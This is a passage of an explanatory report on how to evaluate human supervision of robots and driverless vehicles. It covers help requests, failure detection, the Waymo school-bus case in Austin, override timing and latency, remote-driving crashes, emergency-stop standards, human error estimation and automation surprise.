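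Interventions in field missions have also had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Robinson and colleagues (2022) that compared supervised and fully autonomous robot teams in 16 real-world search-and-rescue missions. People helped when they redirected robots to cover more ground or guided them over difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse. All of the operators were experts, so inexperience can't fully explain the unhelpful interventions.

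An average benefit can hide harmful interventions. If two interventions each add 40 square metres to the area explored and a third loses 50, the average is a gain of 10 square metres. An evaluator should also report what share of interventions did harm and how bad the worst one was. Interventions that change nothing still matter, since they take the supervisor's attention away from other robots.

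### Robots that ask for help

A robot can send a request when it needs intervention, so its supervisor doesn't have to notice the trouble. Most participants in the CSIRO study preferred this to deciding for themselves when to step in. Jiang and colleagues say the preference was particularly strong among novices and recommend fewer prompts for experts. However, their test found no significant effect of experience on the preference, so it would be sensible to try the same prompts on everyone first.

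When robots request help, their software has to solve the signal detection problem, with its own criterion for when to send a request. Suppose a robot fails at 1% of its tasks, and its software sends a request in 95% of those cases and in 5% of the tasks that are going well. In 1,000 tasks, it sends about 10 necessary requests and 50 needless ones. A supervisor who finds that five in six requests are needless may start dismissing them quickly, and the needless requests also lengthen the wait for other requests.

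Detecting failure is particularly hard when a robot runs on a learned policy, a neural network trained to turn camera images into movements. The robot can keep moving smoothly and without hesitation after it has dropped a cup. Researchers have therefore built separate failure detectors for these policies. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) used only successful runs to train a detector that raises an alarm when the policy's inputs or outputs become unusual. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the network's internal activity during both successful and failed runs, then tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

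Both groups set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a successful run triggers an alarm. In signal detection terms, this caps the false-alarm rate, but the hit rate still has to be measured. The limit holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A robot that moves to a building with different lighting may trigger far more alarms than its designers planned for, or fail in a way the detector misses.

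Even a good detector protects only against failures that the person handles correctly. If the robot requests help in 95% of failures and the person answers 90% of those requests correctly, together they resolve about 86% of failures. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car was right to request help, but the person answered incorrectly.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it was travelling east on East Oltorf Street. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The street has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

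A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

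The driving system had handled the situation correctly until it received the answer. It had stopped and requested help with the fact that mattered. Without remote assistance, it might have waited until the bus folded its stop arms, or it might have moved off for some other reason.

### Why the agent may have answered "No"

The NTSB has not published what the agent could see or why the agent gave that answer. Three features of the case could each have contributed, and an evaluator could test all three.

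The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could therefore mean that it was a different kind of bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. "Active signals" is also vague, because it could refer to turn signals or hazard lights, and it leaves out stop arms. A clearer prompt would be "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms extended?", with "Yes", "No" and "Can't tell" as the answers. The car should stay where it is after "Can't tell". Better still, the interface could require the agent to mark the folded stop arms on the image before the car moves, so that she has to look at them.

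Rarity may have mattered too. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If nearly all of these prompts concern buses that are just parked or driving along, an agent would learn to expect "No". Waymo hasn't published how often the correct answer is "Yes", so this is a guess. If most prompts are sent because a bus is loading, the agent would have been more inclined to answer "Yes", which was correct.

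Four cars had passed the bus before the agent replied. Other traffic is usually a good clue to whether a bus's signals are on. If drivers always pass a bus with its signals off, and one in ten passes a bus with its signals on, each passing car multiplies the odds that the signals are off by ten. Four cars would multiply the odds by 10,000 if each driver decided independently, but drivers copy one another, so the later cars add much less evidence than the first. In this case the signals were on, and all four drivers were breaking the law. It is unclear from the account whether the agent noticed them.

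In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated image. A missing US licence seems unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's agents with foreign licences are in the Philippines. Ordinary transmission delay is also an unconvincing explanation, because Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and a school bus keeps its stop arms out for far longer. A frozen image or an unusually bad connection could still have misled the agent, and investigators could check the logs for either.

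### Can the car reject unsafe advice?

The vehicle is supposed to catch such mistakes by refusing unsafe guidance. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it checks every software release to confirm that its driving system refuses unsafe path suggestions. Markey's office found that all seven companies had given some assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but argued that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances.

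A car can reject some kinds of bad advice more easily than others. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can reject it because its sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, the car requested a fact from the agent because its own software had not settled the question, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The road ahead may well have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found no problem with driving on.

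This affects any calculation of risk. Suppose agents give a dangerous answer to 2% of requests and the car rejects 95% of dangerous suggestions in tests. The car would then appear to act on dangerous advice in 0.1% of requests (2% × 5%). But if it can reject almost none of the wrong answers to questions like the one in Austin, the rate for those questions is close to 2%, or 20 times higher. A company should therefore measure rejection separately for each type of request, including requests for facts.

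The simplest protection would be to require more evidence for "No", the answer that lets the car go. A wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for a while. The driving system could have required a second agent to confirm "No", or held the car for as long as its sensors detected any sign of an extended stop arm.

### Waymo's record and the investigations

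The Austin case came after a software fix for a different cause of the same violation. According to Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had been stopping for school buses and then moving off too soon. The driving system gives way to priority vehicles such as buses, but a release that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. The system then sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus, and drove on. Waymo installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

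The filing does not mention remote assistance. The fix keeps the car from moving because of its own error, but a person can still give it a wrong reason to move. Testing the new software without a remote agent would not have revealed this.

Violations continued after the fix. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email sent on 24 November, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district and asked whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo did not stop. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the district had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

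Waymo maintains that its cars do better than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents involved a collision. He added that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. The safety engineer Koopman disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimating in what he calls a rough calculation that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

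The total for human drivers isn't informative unless we know how many stopped buses they meet, and Peña's statement gives no violation rate for either group. The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because most illegal passes by human drivers don't end in a collision either.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said that most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is hard to reconcile with Austin's early count, in which 19 of 23 incidents were known by 24 November, unless many more followed or NHTSA is counting a different set. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis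 are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the inquiry will also look for the causes of the later incidents, so it should show whether agents contributed to any others.

The NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March gives no probable cause, and the agency expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026. Until the investigation ends, the Austin case shows that an agent's wrong answer can lead a car to break the law, but not how often agents answer wrongly.

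### Planting test requests

A company can measure how often agents answer correctly by planting test requests among the real ones. It shows agents recorded scenes with known correct answers, presents them exactly like live requests, and makes sure that no answer reaches a car. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes certification tests, simulations based on recorded events and reviews of sampled work, but does not mention planted requests.

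The test needs scenes of both kinds, because otherwise an agent who answers "Yes" to everything would score perfectly. Suppose a company plants 200 scenes of buses with active signals and 200 of buses without them. Agents answer "Yes" to 156 of the first group (a hit rate of 78%) and 8 of the second (a false-alarm rate of 4%). The sensitivity is then about 2.5 and the criterion about 0.5. Agents can evidently tell the buses apart but answer "No" too readily, so the company should change the prompt or the rule for releasing the car before buying better cameras.

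The company can also use planted requests to test each explanation of the Austin case, by sending agents the same scene with the old or the new wording, and with or without other cars driving past. It needs to assign these versions at random, because otherwise the best agents might happen to get one version. It also needs about 145 scenes with active signals under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 22%.

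However, planting requests probably lowers the miss rate it is meant to measure. If real buses with active signals make up one request in 1,000 and the company raises that to one in 50, agents will come to expect them. Fewer misses improve safety, but the measured rate will understate misses at a centre that stops planting. The company can check for this by varying how often it plants requests and seeing whether agents miss more when targets are rarer. Agents must also be unable to recognise a test, so the scenes can't all come from familiar training videos. The tests take up working time, so the company should run fewer when real requests are waiting.

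An evaluator can also use the same scenes to test the car, by giving the driving system a deliberately wrong "No" in simulation and recording how often it drives on. This would cover the part of the Austin failure that agents' scores leave out. It would also reduce the need to rely on outsiders to find mistakes. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that catch passing cars, and a city without them could have the same violations without any record.

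## Whether an override works in time

A supervisor who answers every planted request correctly may still be too slow to stop a robot. An override is an input meant to overrule the machine's decision, such as a stop command. Override reliability is the probability that, when an override is needed, the supervisor issues it, the link delivers it and the machine carries it out in time.

### Six steps from danger to standstill

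| Step | Starts when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The danger appears on the display | The supervisor is looking at another robot |
| Deciding | She notices it | She waits to see whether the robot will stop on its own |
| Acting | She decides to stop it | She selects the wrong robot |
| Transmission | She presses the button | The command arrives late or not at all |
| Acceptance | The command arrives | The machine rejects it |
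| Physical stopping | The machine accepts it | A wet floor lengthens the braking distance |

Evaluators easily overlook whether the vehicle will accept an override command. Nuro's driving system can override remote input it classifies as risky, and May Mobility's vehicles block expired or unauthorised commands. In a letter to Senator Markey, May Mobility describes its agents as "incapable of overriding the vehicle", so by the definition used here they have no remote override.

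A vehicle can sensibly refuse an outdated suggestion to drive on, but it should usually obey a late stop command unless it would stop somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing. Evaluators therefore need a list of the conditions under which the vehicle refuses to stop, and should test each one.

### The time budget

Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 2 metres per second (m/s) towards a person 6 metres away, and it brakes at 2 m/s². The time available before braking must begin is

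time available = (distance − speed² / (2 × braking rate)) / speed

Braking takes 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre. The robot covers the other 5 metres in 2.5 seconds, and in that time the operator must notice the problem, decide and act, and the robot must receive and accept the command.

Response times vary, and they have a long tail of slow responses. A common way to model this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve. If the supervisor's median response time is 1.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, the share of responses in time is

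Φ(ln(2.5 / 1.5) / 0.5) = Φ(1.02) ≈ 85%

Here Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the supervisor and her command takes another quarter of a second to reach the robot, the round-trip delay is half a second. That leaves her 2 seconds to respond, and only about 72% of responses are in time.

These percentages apply only when she notices the danger. If she notices it 95% of the time and the equipment works 99.9% of the time, override reliability is 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.72, or about 68%. Perfect equipment would raise this by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

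Slowing the robot helps much more.

| Speed | Time available | In time, no delay | In time, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 5.75 s | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.6 s | 96% | 93% |
| 2 m/s | 2.5 s | 85% | 72% |
| 3 m/s | 1.25 s | 36% | 8% |

With the delay, slowing from 2 to 1.5 m/s raises the share of overrides that work in time from 72% to 93%. Removing the delay but staying at 2 m/s would raise it only to 85%.

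Multiplying the average rates of noticing and responding can hide periods when overrides often fail. Suppose a supervisor notices 99% of dangers in quiet hours and 91% in busy ones, and responds in time to 85% of those she notices in quiet hours and 59% in busy ones. Her override reliability is then 84% in quiet hours and 54% in busy ones. If quiet and busy hours are equally common, the overall figure is about 69%, but robots probably need stopping more often in busy hours, so reliability when an override is needed may be closer to 54%. An evaluator should measure noticing and responding together, under the conditions in which people will need the override.

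### How quickly people take over

Most evidence on response times comes from drivers taking back control of a partly automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), reports that mean takeover times in this literature average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

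Such a wide range makes the overall average a poor basis for a time budget. Even within one experiment, the mean doesn't show how long the slowest people take. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. If takeover times had a mean of 2.72 seconds and the same lognormal spread as in the robot example, one driver in 20 would need more than 5.5 seconds, and only about 53% would respond within the robot's 2.5 seconds.

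*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* also found that the mean and standard deviation of take-over times were highly correlated, so an interface that slows the average response probably makes the slowest responses even slower.

Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when a sound or vibration alerted them. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. The studies found no consistent effect of age. They did not test remote supervisors, but a supervisor typing an instruction to one robot when another needs to be stopped is in a similar position to a driver with a phone.

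Urgency affects response time, but the time-budget formula treats response time as independent of the time available. Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, likewise found that the time budget significantly affects takeover time. People given ten seconds may take six because they have the time, and judging an override with a 2.5-second budget by their times would make it look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues recommend distinguishing drivers' ability to take over from their motivation, and an evaluator can do this by testing people with the time budget they would actually have.

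Times from public roads can be shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which each manufacturer's average time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The drivers were presumably test drivers who were watching the road and expecting failures. A remote supervisor may have to open a camera view and work out where the vehicle is before acting, so a remote takeover will often take longer.

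A driver can take over quickly and still control the car badly. Martens and Zhang stress that the meta-analysis measured takeover time, not quality, so a driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane would score well. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* found that fatigue, alcohol, trust and the driving environment, among other factors, affect how well people control the car afterwards. Evaluators can judge a stop button mostly by time, but they need a separate measure of control when the person has to steer.

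### What delay does to remote driving

Latency is the delay in sending information between machine and supervisor. It harms remote driving because steering is a continuous cycle of seeing and correcting. If a car drifts left, the driver turns the wheel right and watches the result. When the picture is late, the car still appears to be drifting, so she turns the wheel further. By the time she sees that the first correction was enough, the car is heading too far right.

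In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?*, Neumeier and colleagues (2019) tested 28 people in a driving simulator. A latency of about 300 milliseconds was enough to worsen their driving. Variable latency did not consistently make it worse, which is surprising because an unpredictable delay should be harder to compensate for. Because the study was small and used a simulator, 300 milliseconds is better understood as a level at which harm is detectable than as a boundary between safe and unsafe.

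Longer delays change how people control a machine. In the early 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied people who controlled a mechanical hand with a delay of a second or more. Participants stopped moving the hand continuously and began to make a small move, wait for the result, and then make the next. This strategy is slow but accurate, and it works for a robot arm because the arm stays still between moves. Someone driving a car remotely could use it only at very low speed, and someone flying a drone in strong wind could hardly use it.

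### The latencies companies reported

In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published one-way latencies from the companies' letters and follow-up correspondence. The last column of the table below adds the latencies in the two directions, assuming they are equal unless the company gave separate figures.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst one-way latency | Approximate typical round trip |
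|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 200–280 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms to the vehicle | Not given | 380 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | 400 ms |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | – |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given | 300 ms |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | Not given | 500 ms |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | – |

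Markey's staff compared the one-way latency figures with the 300 milliseconds that research suggests can make remote driving dangerous. The round trip is the better comparison, because a remote driver who turns the wheel sees the car respond only after signals have travelled in both directions. On that basis, the typical figures for Motional, Nuro and both groups of Waymo centres reach or exceed 300 milliseconds. None of these companies says it drives its vehicles remotely. Tesla allows remote driving but gave no latency figure.

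The companies may also have measured different things. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information, which may leave out the time a camera takes to compress a picture and a screen takes to show it. An evaluator can measure the picture's whole delay by placing a running clock in front of the vehicle's camera, then photographing the clock and the supervisor's screen together. The delay is the difference between the two times shown. The evaluator must measure the command's delay separately, from the button press to the first movement of the brakes.

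Typical latency figures are of little use for judging whether an override will work in time. Waymo's, for example, are medians, so half of its transmissions take longer. If the delivery robot had May Mobility's worst latency of 500 milliseconds in each direction, the supervisor would have 1.5 seconds left, and only half of her responses would be in time. If a poor connection delayed the round trip by 2 seconds, only about 1% of her responses would be in time. A company should report how often delays exceed the limit in its time budget and how long those episodes last.

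### Why advice tolerates delay better

Communication delay usually lengthens a vehicle's wait for a remote assistant's help without affecting how the vehicle controls its motion. Suppose a car has stopped safely at a blocked lane and an agent takes 10 seconds to suggest a way round. An extra 200 milliseconds of communication delay makes the wait 2% longer. The car's software steers and brakes without using the link to the agent, so the delay cannot make the car oscillate.

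Advice can still go out of date, and the Austin school-bus case showed that a vehicle may act on a wrong answer. But the agent's thinking time matters more here than network latency. If an agent takes 10 seconds to examine a scene, the scene can change in that time, and cutting network delay by a tenth of a second makes almost no difference.

The gap between Waymo's overseas and US centres is therefore weak evidence that its overseas advice is more dangerous. Markey's staff acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, but argued that a delay could matter if a vehicle needed advice to escape a life-threatening situation. This is a fair objection to any system that depends on a prompt answer. Aurora tries to rule out such dependence through its safety requirements. According to Interiano, a truck should remain safe if nobody answers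 its request, for example by pulling off the freeway.

An evaluator can test that claim by leaving requests unanswered. The test should include places where the vehicle can't pull over, such as a bridge without a shoulder. It should also include a link that fails halfway through an exchange, since Motional, Nuro and Waymo all say their vehicles stop safely or pull over if they lose the connection.

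A stop command can't tolerate delay as well as advice can, even when both travel over the same link. Motional's agents can direct a vehicle to stop safely while they assess an unusual scene. If the vehicle is still moving and hasn't detected the danger, every tenth of a second of delay reduces the time available to stop. A company that describes its service as remote assistance should therefore measure stop commands separately from advice.

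### Tesla's limits and five crashes

Tesla's main protection in remote driving is a 10 mph speed cap once a person has control. The software also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands.

A lower speed limit greatly shortens the stopping distance. If a remote driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the signal's round trip adds half a second and the car brakes at 3 m/s², the car travels about 12 metres before stopping from 10 mph and about 2 metres from 2 mph.

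Tesla cars have nevertheless crashed while under remote control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, found five such crashes in the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) gives more detail on the first three of them.

| Date and city | What the car hit | Speed |
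|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV, while squeezing past a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph |

Latency may have contributed to the two fastest crashes, since a car at 9 mph travels 2 metres in half a second. It is a less convincing explanation for the Dallas crash, because a car at 0.4 mph travels only 9 centimetres in that time. The remote driver more likely misjudged a narrow gap, although even 9 centimetres could matter there. In Houston, the grass hid the stump, so a faster link would not have revealed it, and a person in the car might have missed it too.

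A safety monitor was in the car in both of the fastest crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Each monitor might have been able to stop the car, but the published accounts don't mention an attempt. A monitor who has just asked a remote driver for help may reasonably assume that the remote driver can see the kerb. Evaluators should therefore test whether monitors know when to override a remote driver as well as the software.

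Tesla's crash reports cover only crashes, so Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision doesn't indicate how safe remote driving is. Five crashes would be a rate of 10% in 50 remote takeovers but 0.1% in 5,000. As Electrek notes, Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote staff intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

By late November 2026, the number of Tesla robotaxi crashes with a remote driver in control was still five, out of 43. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, contrasts this with more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, none of which describes a remote driver in control. This is mostly because Waymo and Zoox don't use remote driving. It doesn't show that their remote staff make fewer mistakes, because the car's own software would have been in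 control in any crash that followed bad advice.

The reporting system makes such crashes hard to find. NHTSA classifies crashes by the type of automation that the company reports as engaged, and Motorhead found that Tesla had reported its system as engaged in all five. In two of the five reports, the driver-type field did not list a remote operator, so only the written descriptions reveal one. Tesla withheld those descriptions from the public until May 2026. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, has asked NHTSA to separate remote operation from remote assistance in the driver-type field. This would make the crashes easier to find, but calculating a crash rate would still require the number of remote takeovers.

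### What an emergency stop has to do

A supervisor's on-screen "Stop" button usually doesn't qualify as an emergency stop under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. The standard requires an easy-to-operate physical control, typically a red button on a yellow background. It must take priority over the machine's other functions and stay engaged until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protection because it works only if someone presses it in time.

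A related standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop a machine.

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts power to the motors immediately |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the system cuts the power |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power and the power stays on |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends on the least equipment, but the machine can take longer to stop. If the delivery robot had no mechanical brake and slowed at 0.5 m/s² without power, it would roll 4 metres from 2 m/s. With powered braking at 2 m/s², it would stop in 1 metre. Many machines therefore have spring-applied brakes that engage when the power goes off.

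A wireless stop command cannot get through a broken link, and the supervisor may not know that the link is broken. The usual solution is to have the control station send a continuous "keep running" signal and the machine stop when it no longer receives it. The machine then stops if the supervisor presses the stop button, the station's battery runs out, or the connection is lost.

Designers then have to choose how long the machine should wait for a missing signal before stopping. Suppose the station sends 20 messages a second and 1% of them are lost at random. A robot that stops after two missing messages in a row would stop needlessly about seven times an hour. One that stops after three would do so about once every 14 hours, and at 2 m/s it would travel only about 10 centimetres further. Real losses come in bursts, for example when a robot passes behind a building, so an evaluator has to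 measure them along the route. Frequent needless stops are a safety problem because staff may be tempted to lengthen the wait or bypass the system.

A portable stop button also looks the same whether or not it is connected. Someone who grabs a disconnected one in an emergency loses time that the time budget doesn't allow for. ISO 13850 therefore requires measures to prevent confusion between active and inactive buttons, such as lighting up only the active ones.

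Legged robots complicate the choice of category because many need power to stay upright. Cutting that power makes the robot collapse, and a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall could hit someone standing 1.7 metres away. The software for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, offers one stop that cuts motor power immediately and another that first lets the robot settle onto the ground. Settling resembles category 1 and is usually gentler, but it requires working balance software. If that software has failed, the supervisor may need the immediate cut even though the robot will fall.

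An evaluator should time an override stop until the robot's whole body is at rest and record how far the robot travels before then. The trials should include a robot on stairs, on a slope, and carrying a load, because a stop that works on a flat floor can cause unexpected motion in these conditions.

### Predicting human error

Engineers often need to estimate the chance of human error before they have enough data to measure it. In human reliability analysis, they start from a typical error rate and adjust it for the conditions. Most methods for doing this come from the nuclear industry.

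Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in a 1983 handbook. An analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each and adjusts it for factors such as stress. THERP also allows for dependence between steps. Suppose one supervisor misses 1% of dangers, and a second supervisor watching the same screen would also miss 1% by herself. If their errors were independent, both would miss one danger in 10,000. But the second may relax because the first is watching. For high dependence, THERP puts the chance that the second also misses it at

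(1 + 0.01) / 2 = 50.5%

Both then miss about one danger in 200, which is 50 times as many.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams developed in the 1980s, uses a shorter list of general task types. A quick, well-practised task has a typical error probability of 2%. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and the analyst judges what percentage of that effect applies. An analyst who chooses 40% gets a multiplier of (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5 and an error probability of 10%. A colleague who chooses 80% gets a multiplier of 9 and an error probability of 18%.

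SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator, estimates error probabilities separately for diagnosis and action. The analyst starts at 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for action, then adjusts both for eight factors, including available time, stress and the quality of the interface. For diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the probability by 10, extreme stress by 5 and a poor interface by 10. Multiplying by all three would give an impossible 500%, so SPAR-H applies a correction that lowers the result to about 83%.

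In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested the accuracy of such estimates by asking 30 British practitioners to estimate the probabilities of 30 errors whose actual rates the researchers knew. The practitioners used THERP, HEART or a third method called JHEDI. About 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual rate, which for an actual rate of 1% means anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. More than a quarter fell outside even that range, though supporters can point out that the results are much better than guessing. A later US study had several teams apply the same methods to the same simulated emergencies and found large differences between teams.

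The methods are likely to be less accurate for remote supervision, because their basic error rates come mostly from other kinds of work. Following a written procedure in a control room with 20 minutes available is very different from stopping a robot within 2.5 seconds. The methods are still useful for finding the weakest step and checking whether two safeguards could fail together, but their results aren't proof that an override is reliable enough.

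### How many successful trials are enough

Direct testing avoids those assumptions but needs many trials. If an override failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 independent trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. For n such trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

| Trials | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
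|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If 30 overrides all work in a demonstration, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten. Testers have to set the number of trials in advance and count every failure. If they repair the system after a failure, they have to start again, because the earlier successes came from a different system.

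Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Ten supervisors who each perform 30 overrides produce 300 trials, but a supervisor who is slow in one trial is more likely to be slow in the others. If the correlation between one person's trials is 0.1, the 300 trials contain about as much information as 77 independent ones (300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1)). The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 4%.

Practice also makes repeated trials less representative. Drivers in the takeover studies responded faster after their first takeover, so a supervisor's thirtieth emergency stop in one afternoon poorly predicts how she would perform her first in six months. Showing that fewer than 1% of unprepared supervisors fail would take about 300 people, each tested once without warning.

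Evaluators can save some of this effort by testing the equipment separately. A machine can press the button 3,000 times overnight and log whether the robot stops. If it stops every time, that would suggest the equipment's failure rate is no more than about 0.1% under the test conditions. Evaluators can then use people only for the trials that need them, including some with a busy screen and a bad connection.

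## How automation surprise arises and how it can be found before use

A supervisor will not press a stop button if she believes the robot has already stopped. Testing the button can't reveal this problem, because the fault is a mismatch between what the robot is doing and what she thinks it is doing.

Woods, Sarter and Charles Billings used the term automation surprise for cases in which automation does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Airline pilots encountered such surprises early. A later paper by Woods and Sarter, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), lists questions that pilots asked about their autopilots, including "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and what it would do next.

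Many surprises begin with mode confusion, a mismatch between the mode a machine is in and the mode its supervisor believes it is in. The mismatch can exist for some time before anything looks wrong. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives an example in which a machine and its user's idea of it diverge at the second input, but the user sees nothing odd until the fourth. Woods and Sarter found that pilots generally noticed a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through a target altitude, and seldom from the displays. If a robot is moving among pedestrians, its first odd behaviour may cause an accident, so evaluators need to find the mismatch itself.

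### Five causes in a moving machine

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate command and gives little feedback, and its users have gaps in their understanding of it. Several design faults can produce this combination. Manuals for drone and rover software contain good examples because they describe behaviour that many users will never have seen.

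Some mode changes happen without anyone commanding them. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, a multicopter in Position mode that loses its position estimate switches to Altitude mode if it still has a height estimate. Altitude mode does not hold the drone in place horizontally. If the pilot lets go of the sticks, expecting it to hover, the wind can carry it into a tree.

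Hidden state is information that determines what the machine will do next but that the supervisor can't see. For example, a robot arm may make a protective stop when someone enters its work area and restart when the area is clear. While stopped, it looks the same as an arm that needs a manual reset, so a technician who steps back to fetch a tool can set it moving. Similarly, PX4's kill switch stops a drone's motors immediately, but they restart if someone flips the switch back within five seconds. After five seconds, the drone has to be armed again.

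One command can also have different effects in different modes. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Bredereke and Lankenau report that the crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. But the autopilot was in a mode in which "3.3" meant 3,300 feet per minute. In flight, the arm/disarm switch on a PX4 drone stops the motors in Manual mode but has no effect in Position mode. Someone who tested the switch in one mode could wrongly expect the same result in the other.

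A silent failure leaves the machine looking normal. The PX4 autopilot can bring a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, the software may have no estimate of the remaining time, in which case the return never triggers and no warning appears. A supervisor expecting the drone to turn round sees it fly on until a simpler safeguard responds to the low battery, regardless of the distance home.

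Finally, the supervisor may not know what the machine does when something goes wrong (its fallback behaviour). ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can be set to make a rover with a low battery try to retrace its route. If the rover can't, it either returns by the ordinary method or stops where it is, depending on the setting. A supervisor who has only seen the rover retrace its route may not know that an ordinary return could take it across a car park.

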